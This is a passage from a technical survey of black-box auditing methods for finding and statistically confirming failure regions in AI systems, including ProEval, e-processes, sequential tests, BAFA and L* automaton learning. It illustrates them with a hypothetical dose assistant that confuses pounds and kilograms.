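where σ² is the variance of the noise in the scores. The variance of the prediction falls from k(x, x) to k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)²/(k(x₁, x₁) + σ²).

Suppose five earlier dose assistants answered questions A and B, both in pounds, and question C, in kilograms. Two failed both A and B, and a third failed only C. The initial predictions are 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C. If σ² is 0.1 and the audited assistant fails A, the prediction for B rises to 0.85 and the prediction for C falls to 0.05, with standard deviations of 0.27 and 0.42.

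After t answers, the estimated failure region is

{x : μₜ(x) + βσₜ(x) ≥ λ},

where σₜ(x) is the standard deviation of the prediction. If the Gaussian assumptions hold, the region contains every input that has at least a certain probability of reaching the threshold. That probability is 50% when β is 0, 16% when β is 1 and 2% when β is 2. For a threshold of 0.5, the region contains A and B when β is 0. It also contains C when β is 2, because 0.05 + 2 × 0.42 = 0.89.

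ProEval next queries the input in the estimated region that has the largest variance. That is B when β is 0 and C when β is 2. A larger β therefore makes the auditor use more queries on inputs that will probably pass.

If the auditor writes new questions, they have no past scores, so ProEval measures the similarity between questions from their embeddings. It can adjust the embeddings with a small network trained on past scores from other questions. It can also prompt a language model to write questions modelled on those that ProEval predicts the audited model will fail.

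Huang and colleagues tested ProEval with 16 models on nine benchmarks of 700 to 2,000 items each, covering arithmetic, reasoning, law, questions about images and judgments of harmful content. To estimate a failure rate, ProEval averages its predictions over all the items and picks questions that reduce the variance of that average. On four benchmarks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target, random sampling and two active testing methods needed 8 to 65 times as many questions as ProEval to come within one percentage point of the true rate. But the researchers counted the fewest questions needed to reach that accuracy, and an auditor who doesn't know the true rate can't tell when to stop. With 13 to 20 questions, ProEval's error was above one percentage point on three of the four benchmarks.

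ProEval reportedly found failures at 2 to 5 times the rate of other methods. When it chose from existing questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 46% to 48% of the reasoning questions and 28% to 30% of the arithmetic ones, compared with 17% and 7% when questions were chosen at random. The gains varied more when a language model wrote new questions. In arithmetic, ProEval's versions produced failures 21% to 31% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for the simpler generators. In reasoning, the ranges were 26% to 40% and 20% to 30%, so ProEval's weakest version produced failures less often than the best simple generator, although its questions were more varied.

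### When past scores mislead

A theorem in ProEval bounds the gap between its estimate of the failure rate and the estimate it would make from the true means and covariances. The theorem doesn't bound the gap between the estimate and the true failure rate. Huang and colleagues say the bound is informative when past models outnumber test items, which can happen when a developer scores many versions of a model during training. In their own tests, the items greatly outnumbered the models.

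The formula as printed seems to require far more past models than that. For 1,319 items (the size of the arithmetic benchmark), one answered question, 95% confidence and the largest variance pass–fail scores can have, the error bound with 1,319 past models is about 25, which is useless for a rate between 0 and 1. The bound falls below 1 only with about 840,000 past models.

ProEval's estimates can be much worse when it learns from unsuitable past models. In one test, a badly chosen pair of models gave up to 100 times the error of a well-chosen pair. ProEval therefore groups models by their past scores, learns only from those in the target's group, and makes no estimate if the group has fewer than three models. Even so, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, estimates based on past scores had larger errors than random sampling on four of seven benchmarks. In a test without past results for the target or past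 scores on the benchmark, ProEval did better than random sampling on six of nine benchmarks and worse on the other three.

Failures that no past model shares are the hardest to find. If every past model answered a question correctly, the question's predicted score, variance and covariances are all zero. The prediction stays at zero whatever the audited system does on other questions, so the question never enters the estimated region. If all the earlier dose assistants handled pounds correctly, this version of ProEval would never choose a question in pounds. The version that uses embeddings could, but only if its embeddings separate the units well enough. A fault in one operator's hidden instructions or unit-conversion tool may well cause a failure that no past model shares.

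### Reinforcement learning as an earlier way to map failures

*Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded* (Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, 2024) maps failures with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Here, the actions are changes to an input, and the reward is higher when the changed input makes the model fail. For image classifiers, the program could choose from 125 combinations of rotation, darkening and saturation changes. It first makes large jumps to survey the whole range, then takes small steps from a chosen point to find where the model's behaviour changes. The resulting map shows which combinations are predicted to cause failures and marks unvisited areas as uncertain. A person then decides which failures matter, and may ignore failures in snow if a self-driving car will operate in a tropical city.

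The program found 499 failures in the image classifier AlexNet, where random search found 33, and 109 in the text summariser BART, where random search found 35. But it tended to concentrate on a few bad combinations, so a high count doesn't mean that it explored widely. The values on the map describe the program's preferences among actions, not failure rates. With only 125 combinations, an auditor could measure the failure rates directly by testing each combination eight times, for 1,000 queries. The method makes more sense for larger sets, and the researchers tried up to 15,625 actions. Like AutoODD, it can try only the changes that someone has listed.

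### Measuring the region on a fresh sample

A region's true failure rate is usually lower than the rate among the inputs that led an auditor to it. Suppose a system fails on 2% of all questions, with no pattern. An auditor sends 1,000 questions and sorts them by topic into 50 groups of 20. There is a 95% chance that at least one group contains two or more failures, an observed failure rate of at least 10%. An auditor who reports the worst group as a failure region is mistaken, because the system's true failure rate on that topic is still 2%.

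The same selection bias affects clusters built around failures and ProEval's selections, which favour inputs the model is predicted to fail. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 48% of the reasoning questions ProEval selected, but that figure measures how often the search found a failure. To estimate the failure rate in a region, the auditor should fix the region's description first, then draw new inputs that match it, in proportion to real use if possible. Making small changes to known failures isn't enough, because the new inputs would share whatever else those failures had in common. To count the earlier queries too, the auditor needs a method that allows for adaptive choice, such as an e-process.

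Estimating the region's mass takes a separate sample of inputs but may not require querying the model, since the auditor only has to check which inputs fit the region's description. If 40 of 10,000 logged questions give the child's weight in pounds, the estimated mass is 0.4%, with a 95% interval of 0.29% to 0.54%. If the model also fails on 30 of 100 fresh questions in pounds (a 95% interval of 21% to 40%), the region contributes an estimated 0.12 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Multiplying the two lower limits together, and the two upper limits together, gives a range of 0.06 to 0.22 percentage points, with at least 90% confidence. An outsider without logs can report the failure rate inside the region but not how often users' questions fall in it.

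### When two prompts are close

In a flight simulator, distance between test cases has a physical meaning, and a failure at one speed makes a failure at almost the same speed likely. Prompts are discrete, and there is no prompt halfway between "pounds" and "kilograms". Two versions of a question, one in pounds and one in kilograms, are very close by the number of changed words, and probably by many embeddings. They may be far apart by ProEval's past scores, but only if the past models differed in how they handled pounds. "Wt 35lb, dose?" and a long message from a worried parent belong to the same failure region, even though they share almost no words.

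A cluster alone is weak evidence for a failure region, because an auditor can choose a similarity measure that groups almost any set of failures together. The evidence is much stronger if a second person, given only the written rule, can produce new inputs that fail far more often than similar inputs the rule doesn't cover. The rule about pounds passes this test whichever embedding the auditor used to find it.

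Some failures may not follow such a rule, perhaps including those that Angell and colleagues made more likely just by rewording a request. If an auditor can't say what the risky wordings have in common, the evidence supports only a list of those wordings and their measured failure probabilities.

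## Valid conclusions from queries chosen along the way

Measuring a failure region on a fresh sample gives a sound estimate only if the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. Most auditors would rather use each answer to choose the next question, and stop when they have seen enough or run out of money. They can still reach valid conclusions this way, but not with ordinary p-values.

### Why an ordinary p-value fails

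A p-value is the probability of a result at least as bad as the one observed, if the claim under test is true. An auditor who rejects claims when the p-value is 5% or lower will reject a true claim at most 5% of the time, if they fixed the number of queries in advance.

Suppose an operator claims that its assistant answers at least 95% of the questions in some region correctly, and the true figure is exactly 95%. An auditor sends questions one at a time, computes the exact binomial p-value after each answer, and stops as soon as it is 5% or lower. The chance of wrongly rejecting the claim is 8% within 7 queries, 14% within 40 and 18% within 100. It keeps rising because each new answer is another chance to reject wrongly. With most kinds of p-value, an auditor who keeps sending questions indefinitely is certain to eventually reject a true claim, as *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024),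 a textbook by Ramdas and Wang, explains.

Statisticians call this "sampling to a foregone conclusion", and it is common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. Treating the extra data as a separate experiment doesn't help, because the standard formulas for combining independent p-values don't apply if an auditor runs a second batch of queries only because the first looked promising.

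Another problem is that when the auditor moves from region to region in response to the answers, the queries don't share a single failure rate, so the auditor can't use a binomial distribution to calculate a p-value.

### Wald's sequential test

Wald solved the stopping problem for a simple case in the 1940s. His sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses, for example that the model fails on 5% of questions in a region and that it fails on 25%. After each answer, the auditor updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the answers so far under the second hypothesis divided by their probability under the first. A wrong answer multiplies the ratio by 0.25/0.05 = 5, and a correct one multiplies it by 0.75/0.95, or about 0.79.

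The auditor chooses two error rates in advance: α, the chance of rejecting the first hypothesis when it is true, and β, the chance of accepting it when the second is true. The test rejects the first hypothesis when the ratio rises to about (1 − β)/α and accepts it when the ratio falls to about β/(1 − α). If α is 5% and β is 10%, these thresholds are 18 and 0.105, and ten correct answers in a row are enough to accept the first hypothesis.

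The auditor may look at the ratio after every answer, because the thresholds allow for that, but they have to commit to the stopping rule beforehand. Acceptance means only that a 5% failure rate fits the answers better than a 25% rate. If the region fails on 12% of questions, the test could end in either acceptance or rejection.

### The stake of a bettor

An e-process removes the need for a stopping rule. The auditor bets against the operator's claim, starting with a stake of 1. Before each answer, the auditor fixes two multipliers, one for a wrong answer and one for a correct answer. The auditor bets the whole stake each time, so after t answers the stake is the product of t multipliers. The multipliers must be chosen so that, if the claim is true, the expected multiplier is at most 1. No betting strategy can then be expected to make money against a true claim, so a large stake is evidence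 that the claim is false.

Formally, an e-process for a claim is a sequence of non-negative numbers E₀, E₁, E₂, … such that

𝔼[E_τ] ≤ 1

for every stopping time τ and every probability distribution that agrees with the claim. A stopping time can depend on anything the auditor has seen so far, but not on answers still to come.

The rule for rejecting a claim comes from Ville's inequality, which holds whenever the claim is true:

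P(E_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

To see why, let α be 5%, so the threshold 1/α is 20, and suppose the auditor stops on reaching it. If the chance of ever reaching 20 is p, the expected final stake is at least 20p. The expected stake can't exceed 1, so p is at most 1/20. The auditor therefore doesn't have to commit to a sample size, as *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes. If the budget runs out when the stake is 12, they can stop and then continue from 12 when they have more money.

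### The questions in pounds, worked by hand

The claim under test is that the dose assistant answers at least 95% of questions correctly in every region of mass 0.4% or more. The auditor bets that the true figure is 75%, which gives the same multipliers as in Wald's test, 5 for a wrong answer and 0.79 for a correct one. If exactly 5% of answers are wrong, the expected multiplier is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 0.79 = 1, and if fewer are wrong it is below 1. If the claim is true, the expected multiplier is therefore at most 1 in every region it covers, so the auditor can switch regions after any answer.

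The questions in pounds have a mass of 0.4%, and the assistant gets 30% of them wrong. An audit of that region might go like this:

| Query | Answer | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0.79 |
| 2 | Wrong | 3.95 |
| 3 | Correct | 3.12 |
| 4 | Correct | 2.46 |
| 5 | Correct | 1.94 |
| 6 | Wrong | 9.71 |
| 7 | Correct | 7.67 |
| 8 | Correct | 6.05 |
| 9 | Correct | 4.78 |
| 10 | Wrong | 23.89 |

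The stake passes 20 at the tenth query, which is typical, and the auditor rejects the claim. Each query adds an average of 0.3 × ln 5 + 0.7 × ln 0.79 = 0.317 to the logarithm of the stake. Since ln 20 is 3.00, a rough estimate of the average number of queries needed is 3.00/0.317 = 9.4. The exact average is nearer 12, because the last wrong answer usually takes the stake well past 20, which this estimate ignores. The probability that the stake passes 20 is 62% within ten queries and 94% within 26.

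Being able to stop at any time lowers the chance of rejecting the claim within a given number of queries. A fixed test of 16 questions in pounds that rejects the claim after three or more wrong answers succeeds 90% of the time, while the bettor reaches 20 within 16 queries 79% of the time. The threshold is also stricter than it needs to be. If the region failed on exactly 5% of questions, the chance of ever reaching 20 would be just under 3%, below the 5% limit, again because the stake overshoots. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) replaces Ville's inequality with an exact equation for audits of limited length, which can help justify a lower threshold.

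To estimate a failure rate instead of testing one, the auditor can bet against every possible rate at once and keep the rates against which the stake has never reached 20. These rates form a confidence sequence, an interval that remains valid at every point in the audit. For 9 wrong doses in 30 runs, the ordinary 95% interval is 15% to 49%. If the auditor spreads each bet evenly over all alternative rates, the confidence sequence gives 10% to 57%.

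### Good bets and forbidden ones

Any bet that meets the restriction is valid, but a badly chosen one may never win. An auditor who bets that 94% of answers are correct, just below the claimed 95%, needs about 63 questions in pounds. An auditor who bets on 25% will usually lose money even though the claim is false, because each correct answer cuts the stake by almost three quarters. Betting that every answer is wrong multiplies the stake by 20 after one failure, but the first correct answer permanently reduces it to zero. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and rule it out.

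The auditor can also lose much of the stake while looking for the right region. After 100 correct answers to questions in kilograms, the stake is so small that the auditor will need about 84 questions in pounds to raise it to 20. The auditor would do better to bet nothing during the search, by setting both multipliers to 1, and to start betting once the search suggests that the model fails on questions in pounds.

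But the auditor has to decide this before seeing each answer. They can't lose a bet and then declare that it was only part of the search. Each restart with a fresh stake of 1 after a loss makes a false alarm more likely, just as each extra look at a p-value does. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* applies the same rule to teams. If one auditor ends with a stake of 6 and another multiplies it by 4 with new queries about the same claim, their joint stake is 24. A third auditor who joins and loses must report the loss.

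*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a Bayesian alternative in which the evaluator stops once the estimate is precise enough. The stopping rule doesn't affect a Bayesian calculation, which depends only on the data and the prior (the probabilities assigned beforehand). But the method assumes that the questions come in random order, and choosing them adaptively may invalidate the decision to stop, so it suits scoring a fixed benchmark better than searching for failures.

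### The model's null and the auditor's null

An e-process can show that a failure region exists. Zhou and colleagues also wanted a rule for ending an audit that finds nothing, so they set up two null hypotheses for the audit to test.

The null hypothesis for the model is that it has no failure mode, meaning that the average score V(S) is at least q in every subgroup S of mass ε or more.

The claim about the dose assistant has this form, with q = 0.95 and ε = 0.004. Rejecting it means the system has failed the audit.

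The auditor's null is a claim about the search. At query t, the auditor picks a subgroup S_t on the basis of all earlier answers. The claim is that by query m, the auditor will have settled on failing subgroups for good:

there is a τ ≤ m such that V(S_t) < q for all t ≥ τ.

Rejecting this means that the system has passed. The auditor tests it by betting the other way, so that correct answers raise the stake.

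Zhou and colleagues prove that no test of the auditor's null is useful before query m. Two auditors could make the same choices up to query m − 1, after which one tests only failing subgroups and the other tests only sound ones. Their data look alike before query m, so a test that rarely rejects the first auditor's null, which is true, will just as rarely reject the second's, which is false. The bets on a pass therefore start at query m. For the dose assistant, a pass would need at least 59 further answers, all correct, whereas about ten questions in pounds are enough for a fail.

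The auditor can run both tests at the 5% level without correcting for multiple testing, because the two nulls can't both be true. If the auditor has settled on failing subgroups, then failing subgroups exist. Both nulls are false when the system has a failure mode that the auditor doesn't find. The audit then ends in a pass, which is not an error under the test's definition. For example, an auditor who asks only about weights in kilograms will miss the dose assistant's failure mode, and the pass will still count as correct.

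If the auditor's strategy is "asymptotically consistent" and m grows without limit, exactly one of the two nulls is true. Consistency means that whenever a failing subgroup exists, the auditor's choices eventually settle below q. Zhou and colleagues give the example of random sampling combined with a good enough statistical model, which will eventually learn where the system fails. A real audit may end before that happens. A random sample of 40 questions has a 95% chance of containing no wrong dose, so a consistent strategy with m = 40 would almost always pass the dose assistant too.

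### Four ways to bet

The simplest test statistic for the model's null is the product of likelihood ratios

E_t = Π p(Y_k; q − δ)/p(Y_k; q), for k = 1 to t,

where Y_k is 1 if answer k is correct and 0 if not, and p(Y; γ) is the probability of Y when a share γ of answers is correct. The calculation for pounds used this statistic with δ = 0.2. Its weakness is the fixed δ. With these multipliers, the stake tends to grow only if more than about 13% of answers are wrong, so a region that fails on 10% of questions violates the claim but will probably go undetected.

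Zhou and colleagues vary the bet in two ways:

| Statistic | Share of correct answers bet on | When the bet starts |
|---|---|---|
| LR | Fixed at q − δ | First query |
| LR-UI | Estimated from earlier answers | First query |
| SR-LR | Fixed at q − δ | Spread over many starting points |
| SR-LR-UI | Estimated from earlier answers | Spread over many starting points |

LR stands for likelihood ratio, and UI for universal inference, a general method for constructing such bets. Before seeing each answer, the auditor uses the previous answers to estimate the share that are correct, giving more weight to values that would have won money so far. The bet stays fair because the estimate never uses the answer the auditor is about to bet on.

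SR refers to Shiryaev and Roberts, who worked on detecting when a process changes. The auditor splits the initial stake into parts and starts betting a new part at each query. Suppose there are 200 equal parts and the first 100 queries are questions in kilograms. The part that starts at query 101 hasn't lost anything on those questions. It begins at 1/200 of the initial stake and has to grow by a factor of 4,000, which takes about 26 questions in pounds. An auditor who bet from the start would need 84.

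### Two experiments

In the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated a system's right and wrong answers to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. The threshold q was 0.85. Three versions of the system did badly on chemistry, with accuracy of 25% to 40% in the worst version and 60% to 77% in the mildest. A fourth version had no failure mode. They simulated 100 audits of each version, with m set to 40 and at most 250 queries per audit.

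An auditor that knew where the failures were could reject the model's null hypothesis after only 15 to 25 queries. Another auditor, without this knowledge, trained small neural networks on the answers so far. It favoured questions with low predicted accuracy, or used an upper-confidence rule if no subgroup looked bad enough. With this adaptive auditor, SR-LR-UI detected failures most often. Starting the bets at many points helped when the auditor also estimated the failure rate, but made little difference with a fixed δ. Two auditors with strategies fixed in advance, one of which sampled evenly across known subgroups, often passed systems that had a failure mode. Systems without a failure mode usually passed under every method, though the adaptive auditors took longer to pass them. Results were similar for m = 10 and m = 70.

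The second experiment used the clinical-notes program, which agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall. The annotators had checked 81 notes in 28 categories, or 2,268 comparisons. The program's accuracy fell below the threshold q of 0.83 in 11 categories. Zhou and colleagues ran 40 audits per method, each with up to 400 comparisons. SR-LR-UI again detected the failures more often than every method except an auditor that was given the weak categories beforehand. The adaptive auditor sampled less accurate categories more often (the rank correlation between accuracy and sampling was −0.84).

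This auditor wasn't given the categories, but the text it learned from included each category's definition, so the weak regions were easy to tell apart. Pounds and kilograms would be much harder to tell apart with most embeddings.

The claim was also easy to refute. The definition lets any set of inputs count as a subgroup, and each comparison had a single recorded result, so the wrong comparisons formed a subgroup with an accuracy of zero. They made up 12% of the total, well above the minimum mass of 5%. For fixed results like these, the model's null means that the overall error rate is at most 0.05 × 0.17 = 0.85%. Someone betting on the true rate of 12% could expect to refute that with about 14 randomly chosen comparisons and no search. The claim would be more interesting if it covered only subgroups that somebody can describe.

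### What the guarantee assumes

Once the auditor has picked a subgroup, they must draw the question from it at random, in proportion to real use. Suppose another assistant answers every question correctly except those about babies weighed in pounds. It always gets these wrong, and they make up 5% of the questions in pounds, or 0.02% of all questions. The claim of 95% accuracy in every region of mass 0.4% is then true. But an auditor who notices the pattern and sends two of these questions will raise the stake to 25 and reject the claim. The auditor has found a real failure, but in a region too small for the claim to cover.

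Zhou and colleagues' first experiment broke this rule. When the auditor chose from existing questions, it usually picked the single question with the lowest predicted accuracy instead of drawing at random from a subgroup. The simulations without a failure mode produced no false alarms, but they couldn't have revealed this problem. Every question in them had at least an 85% chance of a correct answer, so no choice of questions could fall below the minimum accuracy in the claim.

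An outsider who doesn't know the usage distribution can't draw questions in proportion to real use or check that a region has the required mass. Zhou and colleagues recommend that auditors who generate their own questions describe the result in terms of the generator. For the dose assistant, the auditor could test the claim that at least 95% of answers are correct for questions in pounds written by a particular program. About ten queries can also refute that claim, and the auditor doesn't need to know how many parents use pounds.

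A pass is weaker evidence than a fail, even with perfect sampling. It shows only that at least one subgroup chosen from query m onwards met the threshold. The auditor's null hypothesis is that every subgroup chosen after some point fails, so an auditor who finds the failure region but still occasionally explores elsewhere makes the null false. A report of a pass should therefore describe the search strategy, ideally with evidence that it finds planted failures.

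### Bounds from a class of surrogates

*Audit Me If You Can* uses a different method to draw a conclusion from adaptively chosen queries. It estimates a fairness gap, ΔAUC, which is the difference in AUC between two groups of people. A group's AUC is the probability that the system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case, such as a toxic comment, than to a randomly chosen negative one.

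The method, BAFA, starts with a class of surrogates, here all the classifiers that training can produce from BERT, a small language model. After each batch of queries, it considers only the surrogates whose scores are within 0.01 of the audited system's on every input queried so far. These surrogates form the version space.

1. Train one surrogate in the version space to have the largest possible gap and another to have the smallest.
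2. Report the two gaps as the bounds and their midpoint as the estimate.
3. Query the inputs on which these two surrogates disagree most, and repeat.

If some surrogate in the class matches the system on all inputs, the true gap lies between the smallest and largest gaps, give or take the tolerance. This argument doesn't involve probability, so it holds even when queries are chosen adaptively. It requires training to find the real extremes, which training a neural network doesn't guarantee. If training misses them, the interval is too narrow.

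The researchers tested BAFA on two systems, with 20 runs each. The first was a BERT-based detector of toxic comments, which they had biased to produce a gap of about 0.14. BAFA needed 144 queries to bring the average error below 0.02, while stratified sampling needed 5,956, or 41 times as many. The second was GPT-4.1-mini, which they asked to guess people's occupations from short biographies and give confidence scores. The gap between men and women was 0.02 to 0.045. For the same error, BAFA needed 340 queries and stratified sampling needed 1,748, about five times as many. For an error of 0.05, they needed 148 and 212 queries respectively, but with a gap this small, an auditor who sent no queries and reported a gap of zero would also be within 0.05.

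The intervals were reliable only for the toxicity detector, where they contained the true gap in 95% to 99.9% of audit rounds. For GPT-4.1-mini, which is far larger than BERT and built differently, they contained it in only 33% to 37% of rounds. On average, the true gap lay about 0.01 outside the interval. That is less than the target error of 0.02, but it is between a fifth and a half of the gap. The researchers advise treating such intervals as a practical proxy for uncertainty, without a guarantee of coverage.

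Zhou and colleagues' auditor uses a surrogate only to choose questions, so a poor one slows the search and makes a pass less informative, but a rejection remains valid. In BAFA the surrogates determine the bounds, so poor ones can make the bounds wrong. Suppose an auditor adapted BAFA to estimate the dose assistant's failure rate, and no surrogate in the class could tell pounds from kilograms. Correct answers to questions in kilograms would then push both bounds towards zero for all questions, including those in pounds.

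BAFA also requires a numerical score from the system and the correct label and group for every input in the pool, which many outside auditors don't have. The repeated training took 17 to 40 seconds per query on a powerful graphics processor, so saving queries matters most when they are expensive or the operator limits their number.

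## Learning a finite-state model from queries and counterexamples

The tests described so far mostly send one question at a time, but some failures appear only when a user sends several messages in a particular order. An auditor can look for these failures by learning a finite-state model of the system. The model has a fixed number of internal states. Each input produces an output and either changes the model's state or leaves it the same. A computer can then search the model for failures without sending the system any more queries.

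The standard methods assume a deterministic system. Take a simplified dose assistant that always gives the same answer to the same conversation and understands only three messages:

- K gives the child's weight in kilograms.
- L gives the child's weight in pounds.
- D asks for the dose.

The assistant uses the latest number but keeps the first unit it received. If a parent writes that a child weighs 16 kilograms, then gives the same weight as 35 pounds and asks for the dose, the assistant reads the 35 as kilograms and gives more than twice the correct dose. It acknowledges every weight in the same words, and if the parent asks for the dose before giving a weight, it asks for the weight.

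This assistant has five states: one in which it has no weight, and one for each combination of first unit and latest unit. The auditor doesn't know this, but can start a new conversation for each sequence of messages. A program called an adapter turns the letters into real sentences. It also includes the grader, which turns each reply to D into "asks", "right" or "wrong".

### How L* builds a model

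*Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L*, an algorithm that records the system's answers in a table. Each row belongs to a prefix, a sequence that brings the system into some state. Each column belongs to a suffix, a follow-up that helps tell states apart. To fill a cell, the auditor sends the prefix, then the suffix, and records the last answer. If two prefixes have different rows, they must lead to different states, because the same follow-up produced different answers. If their rows are the same, L* treats them as leading to the same state until it finds evidence that they don't.

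The upper part of the table holds the prefixes that stand for states. The lower part holds each of those prefixes with one more input added, which shows where each input leads. L* can draw a model from the table when two conditions hold:

- The table is closed, which means that every row in the lower part matches some row in the upper part. If a row has no match, it represents a new state, and L* moves it to the upper part.
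- The table is consistent, which means that two matching rows in the upper part still match after the same input is added to both prefixes. If they don't, L* adds a suffix that separates them.

For the dose assistant, the auditor starts with the empty prefix. The table needs no columns for K and L alone, because the assistant always acknowledges a weight in the same way. After K, the answer to D is "right", which matches nothing in the upper part, so K moves up. After K, L, the answer is "wrong", so K, L moves up too. The table is now closed and consistent after ten queries:

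| Part of table | Prefixes | Answer to D |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | None | Asks |
| Upper | K | Right |
| Upper | K, L | Wrong |
| Lower | D | Asks |
| Lower | L; K, K; K, D; K, L, K | Right |
| Lower | K, L, L; K, L, D | Wrong |

The first hypothesis has three states, one for each row in the upper part. The row for L matches the row for K, so the hypothesis wrongly puts the assistant in the same state after either unit. A weight in pounds after K leads to a wrong dose, so the hypothesis predicts that L, L, D also does. But the real assistant gives the right dose, because the parent used pounds both times.

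L, L, D is therefore a counterexample to the hypothesis. To repair the table, L* adds every beginning of the counterexample to the upper part: L, then L, L, then L, L, D. The rows for K and L still match, but K, L leads to a wrong dose and L, L to a right one, so the table is inconsistent. L* adds the suffix L, D, which separates K from L. The row for L, K then matches nothing in the upper part and moves up. The new table has five different rows:

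| State | Shortest prefix | Answer to D | Last answer to L, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight | None | Asks | Right |
| Kilograms first, kilograms latest | K | Right | Wrong |
| Kilograms first, pounds latest | K, L | Wrong | Wrong |
| Pounds first, pounds latest | L | Right | Right |
| Pounds first, kilograms latest | L, K | Wrong | Right |

The second hypothesis matches the assistant exactly, and the auditor has sent 37 different sequences to fill the two tables.

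A hypothesis can never have more states than the real system, because each different row requires a separate state in the real system. Each counterexample adds at least one state, so a system with n states requires at most n counterexample queries, including the last one, which returns "yes". According to lecture notes from the University of Oxford (2017), the total number of queries grows polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. If the counterexamples are always as short as possible, the polynomial bound no longer depends on their length.

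### Checking a rule while learning

An auditor who only wants to know whether the system breaks a rule may not need the whole model. Black-box checking, which Peled and colleagues proposed, tests each hypothesis against the rule as soon as L* produces it.

1. Fill in the table until it gives a hypothesis.
2. Search the hypothesis for a sequence that breaks the rule.
3. If there is one, send it to the real system. If the system also breaks the rule, report the failure. If it doesn't, use the sequence as a counterexample and return to step 1.
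4. If the hypothesis obeys the rule, test whether it matches the system. If a test shows a difference, return to step 1. Otherwise, stop and report that the search found no violation.

Step 2 is called model checking and requires no queries. The auditor writes the rule as a second machine, which enters a forbidden state when the rule is broken. The computer runs the hypothesis and the rule side by side and looks for a way to reach the forbidden state. If the hypothesis has 100 states and the rule has 2, there are only 200 combinations to visit.

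Suppose the auditor of the dose assistant has two rules. One forbids wrong doses when the first weight in the conversation is in kilograms, and the other forbids them when it is in pounds. The three-state hypothesis breaks the first rule with K, L, D. The auditor sends these messages, gets a dose that is too high and reports it. The hypothesis also breaks the second rule with L, L, D, but the assistant answers that sequence correctly, so the auditor uses it to refine the model. The resulting five-state model predicts that L, K, D breaks the second rule, and this prediction is correct. Following up the false prediction has led the auditor to a second fault, in which the assistant reads 16 kilograms as 16 pounds and gives less than half the right dose.

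Both wrong doses already appear among the answers that fill the tables, so the auditor could have reported them sooner. *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a monitor that checks every answer against the rules as it arrives. In the paper's experiments, black-box checking needed 21% fewer queries per bug, on average, with a monitor than without one.

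### Approximating the counterexample query

Step 4 is a counterexample query about the whole hypothesis. The simplest approximation is again to compare the system with the hypothesis on random inputs, here whole sequences, which automata theory calls words. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, use

m = (1/ε)[ln(1/γ) + (n + 1) ln 2]

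words, where ε is the tolerated error, 1 − γ is the confidence and n is the number of earlier hypotheses that the auditor has tested in this way. If the hypothesis is wrong on at least a share ε of random words, all m tests pass with probability at most e^(−εm), which equals γ/2ⁿ⁺¹. The risks for successive hypotheses are γ/2, γ/4, γ/8 and so on, and they never add up to more than γ.

For 1% error and 95% confidence, the first hypothesis needs 369 clean words, the second 439 and the tenth 993. Without the allowance for repeated tests, each would need 300.

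Suppose the auditor ignores the rules and tests the three-state hypothesis with random words. Each message is K, L or D with equal probability, and the word ends with probability 0.1 before each new message, so words contain nine messages on average. About 28% of these words reveal a difference between the hypothesis and the dose assistant, so the auditor needs about four words on average to find one. Random words are much less effective when the difference depends on one long sequence. If a system differed from the hypothesis only in conversations that began with one particular sequence of ten messages, only about one random word in 170,000 would reveal the difference.

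When all the tests pass, the auditor can also draw a conclusion about the rule. The hypothesis obeys the rule, so it disagrees with the real system on every word where the system breaks the rule. If they disagree on less than 1% of random words, the system breaks the rule on less than 1% of them. But this percentage applies to the distribution that produced the words, which picks each message at random from three equally likely options, and parents don't choose their messages that way.

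Conformance test suites replace random words with a systematic list. In the W-method, which Pellen and colleagues credit to Vasilevskii and Chow, the auditor assumes a maximum number of states for the real system. Each test starts with a sequence that reaches a state in the hypothesis, continues with a short series of inputs, and ends with a suffix that helps tell the states apart. The suite covers every state and every possible short series. If the dose assistant has at most two more states than the first hypothesis, the series are up to three inputs long. There are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 such series, and one suffix, D, is enough to separate the three states, so the suite contains 3 × 40 = 120 sequences, including L, L, D. A system with at most five states that passes all of them must match the hypothesis.

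This certainty depends on the assumed limit, and the list grows very fast with the number of inputs. Some of the systems that Pellen and colleagues tested accept 200 different inputs, so allowing for two extra states would take more than eight million sequences for each known state. They instead used a randomised suite, in which each test reaches a known state and continues with about ten random inputs.

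An auditor can also compare the hypothesis with a second model of the same system. Wherever the two models disagree, at least one must be wrong, and a query to the real system shows which. In 2018 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used this idea to extract automata from recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a list of internal numbers after each symbol. They learned one model with L* and built the other by dividing the network's possible internal numbers into groups. Khmelnitsky and colleagues note that the two models may agree and both still differ from the network. An outside auditor can't see the internal numbers, so they would have to build the second model from the system's answers alone.

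Testing the hypothesis is often the step that takes longest, especially when each query runs a simulated vehicle. Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2021), in *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications*, reduce the number of these tests by temporarily making the rule stricter. For example, they change "p or q" to "p and q", or shorten the time in which something has to happen. A hypothesis that obeys the original rule may break the stricter one, which gives the auditor a specific sequence to try. If the real system doesn't behave as the hypothesis predicts, the auditor can use the sequence to correct the hypothesis without a round of random tests. If the system does behave as predicted, it has broken only the stricter rule, which doesn't count as a failure. On a model of an automatic transmission, this method made black-box checking up to 66% faster.

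### Evidence from recurrent networks

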